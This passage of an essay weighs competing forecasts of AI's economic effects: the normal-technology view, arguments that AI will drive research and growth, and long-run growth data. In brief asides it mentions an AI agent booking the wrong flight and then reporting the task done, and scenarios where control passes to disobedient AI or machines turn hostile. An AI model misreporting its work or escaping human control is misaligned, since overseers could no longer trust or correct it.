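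The surge had other causes besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and by the early 1920s industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think these changes and electrification reinforced each other, so the 1920s are not a good measure of what electricity could do by itself.

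*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020), a more recent study, also casts doubt on how much of the delay came from reorganisation. It compares industries that needed a lot of power with industries that needed little, using data from large urban American counties between 1890 and 1940. The gap between them changed more in places within 70 km of an early hydroelectric plant, and the difference was visible by 1900. By 1920, productivity in the power-intensive industries had grown about 10% more, relative to the others, in places near hydropower. Firms there also changed their equipment and workforce within ten years.

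Electrification was therefore slow nationally but fast where power was cheap. This weakens the comparison with AI, because anyone with an internet connection can already use a capable model at little or no cost. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that adoption of AI is now limited by reliability rather than access, which would explain why hospitals hesitate. But reliability is partly a technical problem. If developers quickly made AI reliable enough, they would remove one of the main barriers to adoption.

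### Why benchmark scores may mislead

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to match or beat human experts within a few years on most existing benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published by the magazine Asterisk, says this could happen by 2027 or 2028. The two wrote it with their best-known opponents, whose April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI automating AI research and soon far surpassing humans.

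The two sides disagree about how much the scores mean. A model that fixes bugs better than any engineer might still be unable to do an engineer's job, which also involves working out what the software is for and whom to ask when the instructions make no sense. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' analysis of the essay, argues that this gap exists because tasks that are easier to score tend to be less like professional work, which depends heavily on context.

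Reliability is a separate problem. If a system gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and cannot correct its errors, it will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Both sides said in their joint statement that they would not be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight, but AI might make errors that a person would not, such as booking a flight to London by accident and then reporting that the task was done.

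According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard, Narayanan and Kapoor have since helped write a paper on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. This is a sensible way to test their view, since they could no longer use reliability to explain slow adoption if it caught up.

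### Intelligence and power

Many forecasts of superintelligence rank animals, humans and future machines on a single scale of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a scale exists, and think power, the ability to change one's environment, matters more. Humans today are far more powerful than their ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, although their brains are much the same. AI is one more of these tools, so the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI.

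In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, makes fun of the first part of this argument, that intelligence is too vague to compare. It points out that size is hard to define too, since a long thin snake might be larger or smaller than a person depending on the measure, yet nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is larger. This is a good reply to the claim about vagueness, but it doesn't answer the point about power, because a brilliant system with no access to money, machines or networks could do very little.

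*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay on Substack, argues that people are already giving AI that access. The American armed forces use it, and some people let it answer their messages unsupervised. The essay also argues against counting a person and an AI as one unit, because every improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in human ability. In chess, teams of humans and computers used to beat the best computers, but by about 2013 the humans no longer added anything.

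Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as unusual because sheer computing speed helps so much. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The 2026 essay disputes both predictions. It cites estimates that language models have overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting and could match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. On persuasion, it cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about the people it was debating. Neither result refutes Narayanan and Kapoor, because a team of good forecasters is harder to beat than one, and getting someone to harm their own interests is harder than winning a debate. Still, both are evidence that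 the human advantage is smaller than they assumed.

### AI inside society

In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi criticise the idea of superintelligence for a different reason. They argue that writers on AGI imagine a substance that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress behind. These stories are at least twenty years older than the language models that now seem to confirm them. In their account, a language model is a remarkably good statistical model of what humans have written, including computer code, and its effects will depend on how an imperfect technology interacts with imperfect social systems.

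Farrell and Shalizi think AI can be a normal technology and still be strange. They complain that tales of all-powerful machines are "not nearly weird enough", and say that much of the strangeness has already arrived. They think nobody can predict the consequences, but researchers can study them as they happen.

Farrell and Shalizi's argument doesn't particularly support slow change. A technology that works through institutions can still disrupt them quickly, so anyone who accepts the argument has reason to doubt confident forecasts of either gradual change or sudden takeovers. A system's origin also doesn't determine what it can do. A program that learned from human writing might still make plans, spend money and direct other programs. Finding out whether it behaves like an independent agent requires observing it.

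### Can better AI remove the barriers?

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to the most cautious users. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic system, but its doctors can already ask a chatbot about a treatment plan. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

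Narayanan and Kapoor reply by distinguishing deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but those people still have to learn what it is good for and change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

That answers the argument about ordinary users better than the argument about AI laboratories. In the project's scenario, laboratories, governments and armed forces are the adopters who matter most. Laboratory staff are skilled users, face little regulation and can try a new model as soon as it exists. If AI accelerated their research enough, slow adoption by hospitals would hardly matter. The project expects this acceleration to start within two to ten years of its 2025 article, and to produce systems capable enough to overcome the remaining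 obstacles.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that many of those obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. A better model would still need data from the real world, and might need permission to collect it. The AI Futures Project replies that such a model might need less data. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so the twenty years that self-driving cars took may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns. This comparison leaves out the sixteen years teenagers have already spent watching how people and objects move. But a general AI system might also start with broad experience, and so could learn to drive quickly too.

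*AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes more about timing. It says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong that the labour market will still be recognisable in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that AI's effects will be profound, so part of this dispute is about the word "normal".

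The disagreement about danger is more substantial. The 2026 essay raises the same worry as Suleyman, that a few people could do enormous damage, for instance by designing a pathogen with AI. That would require neither an autonomous AI nor widespread adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, the capacity to adapt to harms that nobody foresaw. That may be wise, but slow diffusion gives less protection against this kind of misuse than against mass unemployment.

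### What would count against the normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. High benchmark scores would not count against them either, since they expect those too. They do name several observations that would:

- *Strong AGI within a decade.* In the joint statement, strong AGI means AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. If someone developed and deployed it within ten years or so, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that their view would have failed or stopped being useful.
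- *Self-improving AI.* They don't think AI that improves itself would lead to superintelligence, but they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves it.
- *Fast effects after capability thresholds.* They plan to track when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. If large effects soon followed, the outside barriers would have been weaker than they thought.

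The last of these is the most useful because it could provide evidence well before strong AGI. If agents became reliable enough to do most of the work in a field and the field still changed slowly, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

Whether the world looks different over the next few years would be a poor test of the two views. In a November 2025 statement, both sides said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that early 2029 would look basically like the present. The three *AI 2027* authors who signed it gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival.

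Their shared expectation that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029 may already be wrong. In 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology* cited an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Mathematics needs no laboratories or human volunteers, so Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits should matter least there. They would find a comparable result in medicine much harder to explain.

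## The third view: general AI as the force that decides the rest

The normal-technology view mostly concerns how long people take to adopt inventions, while the dominant-driver view starts with the research that produces them. If general AI could do the work of scientists and engineers, new technologies might be developed much faster, even while hospitals and air traffic controllers kept using their old equipment.

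The argument has four steps:

1. New technologies come from research.
2. Research is mostly cognitive work, such as thinking of hypotheses, planning experiments and interpreting results.
3. General AI could do that work, in quantities that grow with the supply of computing power.
4. General AI would therefore set the pace of every other field.

The third step separates AI from the microscope, which helped researchers but couldn't replace them. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours explains the difference using cash machines, which took over one of bank tellers' tasks while the tellers moved to others. A machine that could also run the bank's computers, help plan its strategy and advise its customers would leave tellers few other tasks to do. If the same system could work in a laboratory, it would supply the kind of flexible labour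 that humans have provided until now and that, according to 80,000 Hours, has driven progress.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. Inexpensive AI reasoning might help every field without determining how fast any of them advances, if laboratories, trial volunteers or money were scarcer than ideas.

### Good, Bostrom and Karnofsky

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than itself. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because each machine might improve on its predecessor by less than the one before, until progress levelled off. Good also called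 the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the case for AI's primacy in *Superintelligence* (2014). He preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help people manage nanotechnology's dangers, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. He also thought that the first project to build superintelligence might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

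In "The Most Important Century", a 2021 series of blog posts, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky focused on what he called PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", and set aside whether a machine would have a mind like ours. A collection of separate systems would qualify if together they could do everything people now do to advance science and technology. Someone who doubts that anyone will build Good's machine could therefore still expect PASTA. But the standard is demanding, because AI that did all the thinking and left people to run the experiments would not meet it.

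AI researchers have been split on Good's idea for years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument roughly even odds (41–60%) of being broadly correct, as in the surveys of 2016 and 2022. A separate question concerned the period after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents typically thought explosive technological progress unlikely within two years of that point (a median chance of 20%) but likely within thirty (80%).

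### Human and AI research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) try to quantify the argument. They start from the fact that human research effort grows slowly, by about 4% a year. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make the same contribution.

Two trends increase the number of AI researchers that developers could run. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for GPT-3.5, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Multiplying the two rates gives about 25-fold growth a year in the number of AI researchers that developers could run.

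MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. They divide AI's growth rate of 2,400% a year by the human rate of 4%, which makes the gap look larger than it is. At 4% a year, human effort doubles in about eighteen years, while AI effort, growing 25-fold a year, doubles in about eleven weeks. Measured by doubling time, AI effort grows about 80 times faster.

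The estimate that costs fall tenfold a year may also be too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with prices and with the growth of *effective training compute*, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. Effective training compute has been growing about tenfold a year, and they treat each doubling as halving the cost of running a model. But a calculation in one of their footnotes implies that it must quadruple to halve the running cost. Running costs would then fall only about threefold a year, and the AI workforce would grow about eightfold.

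But the calculation only adds researchers of the same ability, and better researchers might matter more than additional ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall that in 1999 Garry Kasparov beat "the world" at chess, playing against tens of thousands of people who voted on moves that strong players had suggested.

Rapid growth in AI's contribution has little effect on total research while AI's share is small. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match the total human contribution, which they call parity, within two decades. They consider two cases for the following ten years.

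| Growth per year | Trend in early 2025 | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | 4.5-fold | None | 2-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | At least 25-fold | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | – | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

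In the conservative case, power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing by the time AI reaches parity, and AI does not speed up its own development. Even so, 100,000 AI researchers growing fivefold a year would outnumber the world's ten million human researchers in under three years. The assumption that algorithms will keep improving 2.5-fold a year for a decade is less conservative. Developers have found many improvements by experimenting with larger and larger training runs, so progress might slow more than assumed once the runs stopped growing.

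### A century of progress in a decade

More research effort doesn't produce progress in proportion. Researchers duplicate one another's work, and they tend to find the easiest ideas first. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both problems with a standard formula from growth economics:

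growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^−β

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75, so a hundred times more researchers produce only about thirty times more progress. They set β at 2.4, so ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

They then work out how much research effort would fit a century of ordinary progress into ten years:

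1. With researchers growing at 4% a year, technology settles into growth of 4% × 0.75 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year.
2. To make that ten times faster at once, research effort must jump about 21.5-fold (10^(1/0.75)).
3. To keep up the speed as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade.
4. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives roughly 620.

Research effort would therefore have to rise about 600-fold in ten years, close to doubling every year. Growth of 25-fold, eightfold or fivefold a year would all be more than enough. In the conservative case, effort rises ten million-fold and the formula gives more than three hundred years of progress. Returns diminish severely, since going from a 600-fold to a ten million-fold increase only triples the progress. A bigger doubt is whether λ and β would hold for an increase of this size, because economists estimated them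 from a period when research effort grew by about 4% a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect uneven progress. Mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology should speed up most, because researchers can advance them by reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development should lag because their experiments are slow or expensive. They argue that other fields could supply a century of progress in a decade even if medicine and particle physics didn't advance at all. That is a fair defence of the average rate of progress, but it weakens the claim that AI would determine how fast every field advances. It also leaves the two people of 2023 without an answer, since biology includes both fast simulations and slow trials. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful about biology.

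Two pieces of the paper's evidence have changed since it appeared in March 2025. The first was that the length of machine-learning tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a doubling time of about four months for a stricter measure of reliability.

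The other was OpenAI's score of about 72% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing real software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI audited the benchmark and found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the problems they often failed had tests that rejected correct answers.

The shorter doubling time brings forward the date when AI might reach parity, while the faulty test removes one reason for thinking that date was close. Neither affects the calculation of what would happen afterwards, which depends on computing power, algorithms and how research responds to more effort.

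### Three versions of the claim

People who say that AI will decide the rest can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

| Version | Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | AI improves AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating | How much each increase in research effort improves AI |
| Automation | AI and robots do most work, so the economy can multiply its own workforce | The cost of AI workers and robots, and the range of jobs they can do |
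| Control | Whoever or whatever controls advanced AI settles who holds power, and for which ends | Who commands AI systems, whether the systems obey, and whether rivals can resist |

#### Feedback

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, a feedback loop in AI research sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of AI software, and continues to do so over many doublings. Most inventions don't meet a condition like this. The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, appeared in 1959. It must have saved its own designers some time, but this hardly sped up the development of the next photocopier.

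They think AI has about an even chance of passing, and that it could improve a long way first. By one estimate, a language model uses about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human uses by adulthood. Humans may not be near the limit either. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Bostrom's remark that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization".

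Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI systems to be able to design their own successors without human help by December 2028 (*Import AI 458*, 2026). He compares such a system to a 3D printer that could print a finer print head for itself, and argues that AI cannot be a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects. His forecast has a date, so people can check it, but his company has a commercial interest in the technology's success. He also reports that colleagues who used to write code now spend much of their time checking what AI has written. This gives some reason to doubt the forecast, because checking could become the slowest step in building new systems.

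If this forecast fails, that would count much less against MacAskill and Moorhouse than against Clark, because their conservative case includes no feedback loop.

#### Automation

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask what would happen to the economy if AI could replace human labour in most jobs. A firm can spend its profits on more machines, but labour is the key input that reinvestment has never been able to multiply. With a limited number of workers, each extra machine adds less to output than the one before. AI would let the firm use its profits to expand its labour as well.

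One of their calculations assumes no technological progress. Output depends on labour and capital, with labour given a weight of 70%, and people reinvest a share *s* of output. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than *s*^(10/7) × $150,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost by assuming that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that AI software could match it with the same amount of computation. At the prices they used, an AI worker would cost about $15,000 in hardware and electricity, so reinvesting 20% of output would be enough. Western countries have saved that share of output in the past.

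The result depends heavily on how much computing the brain is assumed to do. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, towards the high end of the estimates they cite, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest everything it produced. But hardware prices had been halving roughly every two and a half years, and at that rate they would offset a tenfold difference in little more than eight years. The estimate also leaves out robots, and industrial robots cost around $100,000 each.

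One objection is that a larger AI workforce might not raise the average person's income, just as doubling a country's population can double its output and leave incomes unchanged. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that human incomes could rise a great deal without new inventions, since most countries' output would grow many times over if everyone in them lived as their richest residents do now.

Their other calculation adds research. Every worker and machine can use a new idea, so output grows by more than it would from extra workers and machines alone. The extra output pays for more AI workers, which produce more goods and ideas, and growth speeds up. With standard estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, this happens as long as doubling labour and capital, with technology unchanged, raises output by at least 60%.

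AI could speed up other technologies largely by making the world rich enough to pay for them, even if AI researchers were no more creative than human ones. This is a different route to AI's primacy from the one MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They advise against much confidence in that figure because it relies on economic models applied far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. Tasks that AI could not do would hold growth back.

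#### Control

AI might determine the long-run future without raising growth. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials, who can desert them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a leader with loyal automated forces would no longer need those people's consent. Such a regime might also last much longer, because human supporters age and can change their minds, while AI systems could be stored and copied unchanged.

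A country growing at 2% a year could in principle do this, so slow economic growth would be weak evidence against the control version. Fast growth would make it easier, because a small lead in AI could turn into a large lead in wealth and weapons. AI could also decide the future if nobody can make advanced AI obey reliably, because control might then pass to the AI systems themselves.

The danger of AI-assisted coups is much easier to establish than the claim that whoever wins one will determine the next thousand years. Copying a text doesn't guarantee that later rulers will read it the same way, and rival states would have strong reasons to resist. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe ways values could become fixed for a very long time, but they don't show that this is likely.

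### Research needs experiments

Biologists need experiments to learn whether a drug is safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments would slow progress, but think progress would still be very fast. AIs could re-examine old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and put enormous effort into choosing the most informative experiments to run. People could move from desk work to laboratory work under AI direction, and robots could eventually take over that work.

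They also adjust the formula so that thinking makes up 70% of research effort, and physical work and equipment make up 30%, because labour accounts for about 70% of American spending on research and development. If the physical part doesn't grow, thinking has to increase about 7,000-fold in ten years instead of 600-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, still far below the ten million-fold increase in their conservative case.

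The adjusted formula can overstate the effect of more thinking, because it assumes that thought can replace experiments without limit. It counts a million times more thinking in the same laboratories as about 16,000 times more research. That may be roughly true of theoretical economics, where laboratories hardly matter, but it can't be true of drug trials.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less favorable formula, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. It assumes that AI first takes on the work it can do in parallel, so additional researchers soon have to wait for experiments that must happen one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises technological growth to 19.6% a year. That is above the roughly 15% they need for a tenfold speed-up, but it ignores that ideas get harder to find. They concede that on this formula the case "no longer seems clear".

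That footnote deserves more weight than they give it. They still conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI reaches parity. They make a good case for a large acceleration in fields that depend on reasoning and simulation. But the tenfold figure for technology as a whole depends on how far thought can replace experiment, which they assume more than they demonstrate.

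### Important does not mean solely responsible

Suppose AI systems design a vaccine in 2040. Earlier biologists will have collected the data, a government may have paid for the work, and volunteers will have tested the result. AI might therefore be essential to the vaccine without being its only cause.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that institutions and culture may drive progress in ways its argument leaves out, and that they may be too weak to support a century of progress in a decade. It adds that AI could change the world as much as the steam engine did even if it were "just" another general-purpose technology. This last point is about how large AI's effect could be, which the wave view doesn't specify.

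MacAskill and Moorhouse give more weight to causes other than AI than many who expect superintelligence do. They reject the idea that everything depends on whether developers make AI safe, and point out that most of the problems of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines or spinning jennies. They expect AI to bring forward decisions about nuclear weapons, surveillance and the ownership of resources in space, and people could make any of these decisions well or badly.

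On this account, AI changes how quickly and in what order other technologies arrive, but people still influence what they are for. A government that used AI to research vaccines would get a different world from one that used it to research weapons. The argument from research effort therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that AI would set the pace of technology than to the claim that it would set the direction. Establishing the claim about direction would also require the control version.

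### AI depends on other technologies too

AI needs chips, electricity and a lot of money. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labour force. If the construction of chip factories and power stations determined how quickly that number grew, it would also determine how quickly AI progressed, and AI would look more like one technology in a cluster.

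Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that limits on land and energy would still allow output to grow at least a hundredfold, which at 30% a year would take about eighteen years. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy that people use, and buildings cover only one or two per cent of habitable land. Accumulating enough capital would be harder, because the stock of machines and buildings would have to grow about twice as fast as China's economy did in its best years.

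MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to relieve the shortage of capital. A robot that costs $100,000 and works five times as many hours as an employee on $50,000 a year would pay for itself in under six months. This assumes the robot can do the job, and they describe the general-purpose robots of 2025 as about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person. They also imagine automated factories that could reproduce themselves in two years. If three quarters of the factories did only that, their number would double about every two and a half years. That is growth of about 32% a year, just above the threshold for explosive growth.

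The dominant-driver view could be right even though AI depends on chips and power, because AI could still affect those industries much more than they affect it. If AI could design better chips and run the factories that make them, each shortage would give AI's owners a reason to use more of it. If AI could do the design work but every new power station still took years, electrical engineers and planning officials would have as much influence on the pace of technology as AI researchers.

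## Does economic history show waves, steady growth or acceleration?

People who hold the three views appeal to different parts of history. Wave theorists such as Perez start from the clusters of technology that have appeared every 40 to 60 years since the 1770s. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. Those who expect general AI to set the pace of other technologies usually cite the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Growth seems to have become many times faster after each and never returned to its old rate.

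These precedents lead to different forecasts. A technology like electricity might raise growth for a while, or merely stop it from falling, whereas one like farming would make the whole economy grow faster from then on. Growth statistics are of limited help in choosing between these forecasts, because they are best for the last 150 years, when growth in the leading economy hardly changed, and worst for the periods when the largest changes happened.

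### Waves of about fifty years

Korotayev, one of the forecasters who expect medicine to lead the next wave, has also looked for long waves in output figures. In *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, Korotayev and Tsirel (2010) treated world output from 1870 to 2007 as a sum of regular cycles and measured the strength of each. They found a cycle of 52 to 53 years, close to the length Kondratiev had proposed. They estimated that if no such cycle existed, chance would still produce one this strong in 4 to 5% of tests.

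That is just inside the conventional 5% limit, and 137 years of data cover only about two and a half cycles of this length. *Wavelet Estimation of Kondratieff Waves* reports that critics question the existence of long waves because there are too few observations for a rigorous spectral test. The period also includes two world wars, the Depression and the long boom that followed, so one deep trough and one high plateau could account for much of the pattern. Wavelet analysis suits economic history better because it lets a cycle's length and strength vary over time, but it doesn't solve the problem of having so few cycles.

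Korotayev, Bilyuga and Shishkina (2020), in *Which Countries Generate Kondratieff Waves in Global GDP Growth Rate Dynamics*, conclude that developing countries now generate the Kondratieff wave in world growth, whereas the richest countries generated it in the previous era. If new general-purpose technologies appear in rich countries first, the current wave may have more to do with poorer countries catching up than with new technology.

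Some forecasters still use long waves to explain the present. In *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), the technology policy think tank ITIF points out that US output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 but has grown by only 1.6% a year since. ITIF suggests that the economy has exhausted the older general-purpose technologies, and hopes that AI will bring the next upswing.

However, the average for 1947 to 2007 hides an earlier slump. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a Dallas Fed article by Wynne and Derr, describes two slowdowns. The first lasted from the early 1970s until the computer boom of the mid-1990s, and the second began around the financial crisis of 2007–09. They began about 35 years apart, which fits poorly with a 52-year wave.

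The evidence for a regular cycle in output is therefore weak. This is a bigger problem for Kondratiev's theory than for Perez's, because she dates her revolutions by their technologies and institutions, and her theory doesn't depend on them occurring at regular intervals.

### Two per cent a year since 1870

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) discusses a graph by the economist Charles Jones of US income per person since 1870. A line rising by 2% a year fits the data well. Income fell far below the line in the Depression and recovered during the Second World War, and there has been no lasting departure from the line.

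Electricity, the car and the computer all spread during those years, but none changed the growth rate for long. Factory productivity surged in the 1920s, when factories finally reorganised around electric motors, but even that had no lasting effect on the growth rate. This suggests that one more general-purpose technology wouldn't change it either. A handful of technologies in one country is a small sample, but they are the closest precedents for AI as the wave and normal-technology views describe it.

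The record is consistent with electricity and computers having been important. Because ideas get harder to find, growth might have fallen well below 2% without new inventions on that scale. AI could be the invention that keeps growth at 2% for another thirty years. It would then matter a great deal, even though the graph would show no change in the growth rate.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate beyond 2%, although he expects that tasks which remain slow will hold it back.

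Other economists doubt that productivity grows by a steady percentage. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% a year once it reaches 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compared the two patterns across countries and periods. The data favoured constant amounts even when they started by assuming this pattern was unlikely.

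This doesn't contradict the 2% record, since income per person also rises when firms add machines or workers become better educated. But it suggests that 2% growth may be harder to sustain than it looks on the graph. Philippon's model allows the size of the steps to change in the distant past, so even this gloomier description of growth includes occasional breaks.

### What different growth rates would mean

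Suppose a person earns $80,000 now, and income per person grows at the same rate every year for 25 years.

| Growth per year | Income after 25 years | Multiple of today's income |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $131,000 | 1.64 |
| 2.3% | $141,000 | 1.77 |
| 30% | $56 million | 706 |

An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth, sustained for 25 years, adds about $10,000 to annual income per person by the end. At 30% growth a year, income doubles every two years and eight months. The usual threshold for explosive growth refers to world output, so the last row matches it only if population stays constant.

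Wynne and Derr make a similar comparison in a chart that covers US output per person from 1870 to 2050. They calculate that it has grown by about 1.9% a year so far, and they draw four possible futures:

- The old trend continues, with AI as the latest technology that sustains it.
- AI adds 0.3 points to annual productivity growth for ten years.
- Machines surpass human intelligence and learn to produce everything, which ends scarcity.
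- Machines surpass human intelligence, turn hostile and drive humanity extinct.

Wynne and Derr see little evidence for either extreme future and consider the small boost more reasonable. Because the boost lasts only a decade, it would raise 2050 income by about 3%, or just under $4,000 for the person in the example. They call such a gain "not trivial but not earth shattering either".

The chart leaves out most of the possibilities between its small gain and a singularity. Wynne and Derr used 0.3 percentage points a year, the bottom of a range by economists at Goldman Sachs that runs up to 3 points and has a median of 1.5. After ten years, incomes would be about 16% above trend at the median and about a third above it at the top. Both gains are much larger than the one in the chart, and neither requires a singularity. The article carries a notice that its views are the authors' own and not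 the Federal Reserve's.

Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) present three scenarios, including a middle case, in a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, whose parent company sells AI. The scenarios run only to 2030. AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in the modest one, while in the extreme one it does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. The scenarios illustrate what follows from different assumptions about AI and are not evidence for any of those assumptions.

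### Faster growth over thousands of years

A graph that starts in 1870 leaves out the last time growth changed. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post based on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the next seven took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doublings then stopped getting shorter, and the one that ended in 1995 took 20 years.

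These figures measure total output, which can rise with population even if nobody gets richer. That is largely what happened for most of history. The economists Ashraf and Galor found that between the years 1 and 1500, better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration by a feedback between population and technology. A larger population produces more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Those ideas let the land feed more people, who have still more ideas. If so, population should grow faster as it gets larger, and Kremer found that over most of history its growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. He also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more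 people had faster technological progress.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, works with total output and a more general formula:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here *Y* is the size of the world economy and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, the economy grows by the same percentage every year. If *B* is 1, its growth rate doubles whenever its size doubles, as in Kremer's account of population. Roodman adds terms for decay and for random shocks such as epidemics, and fits the equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His preferred value of *B* is 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

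Without limits or bad luck, any value of *B* above zero eventually produces infinite output. Roodman's median date for this is 2047, though he doesn't believe it will happen. In 1960, three researchers used a similar formula to project that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, and population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year. Roodman regards the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources and output crashes to zero just as it begins to explode.

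The formula also fits modern history badly, underestimating output in the first century of the Industrial Revolution and predicting too much acceleration after 1960. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend.

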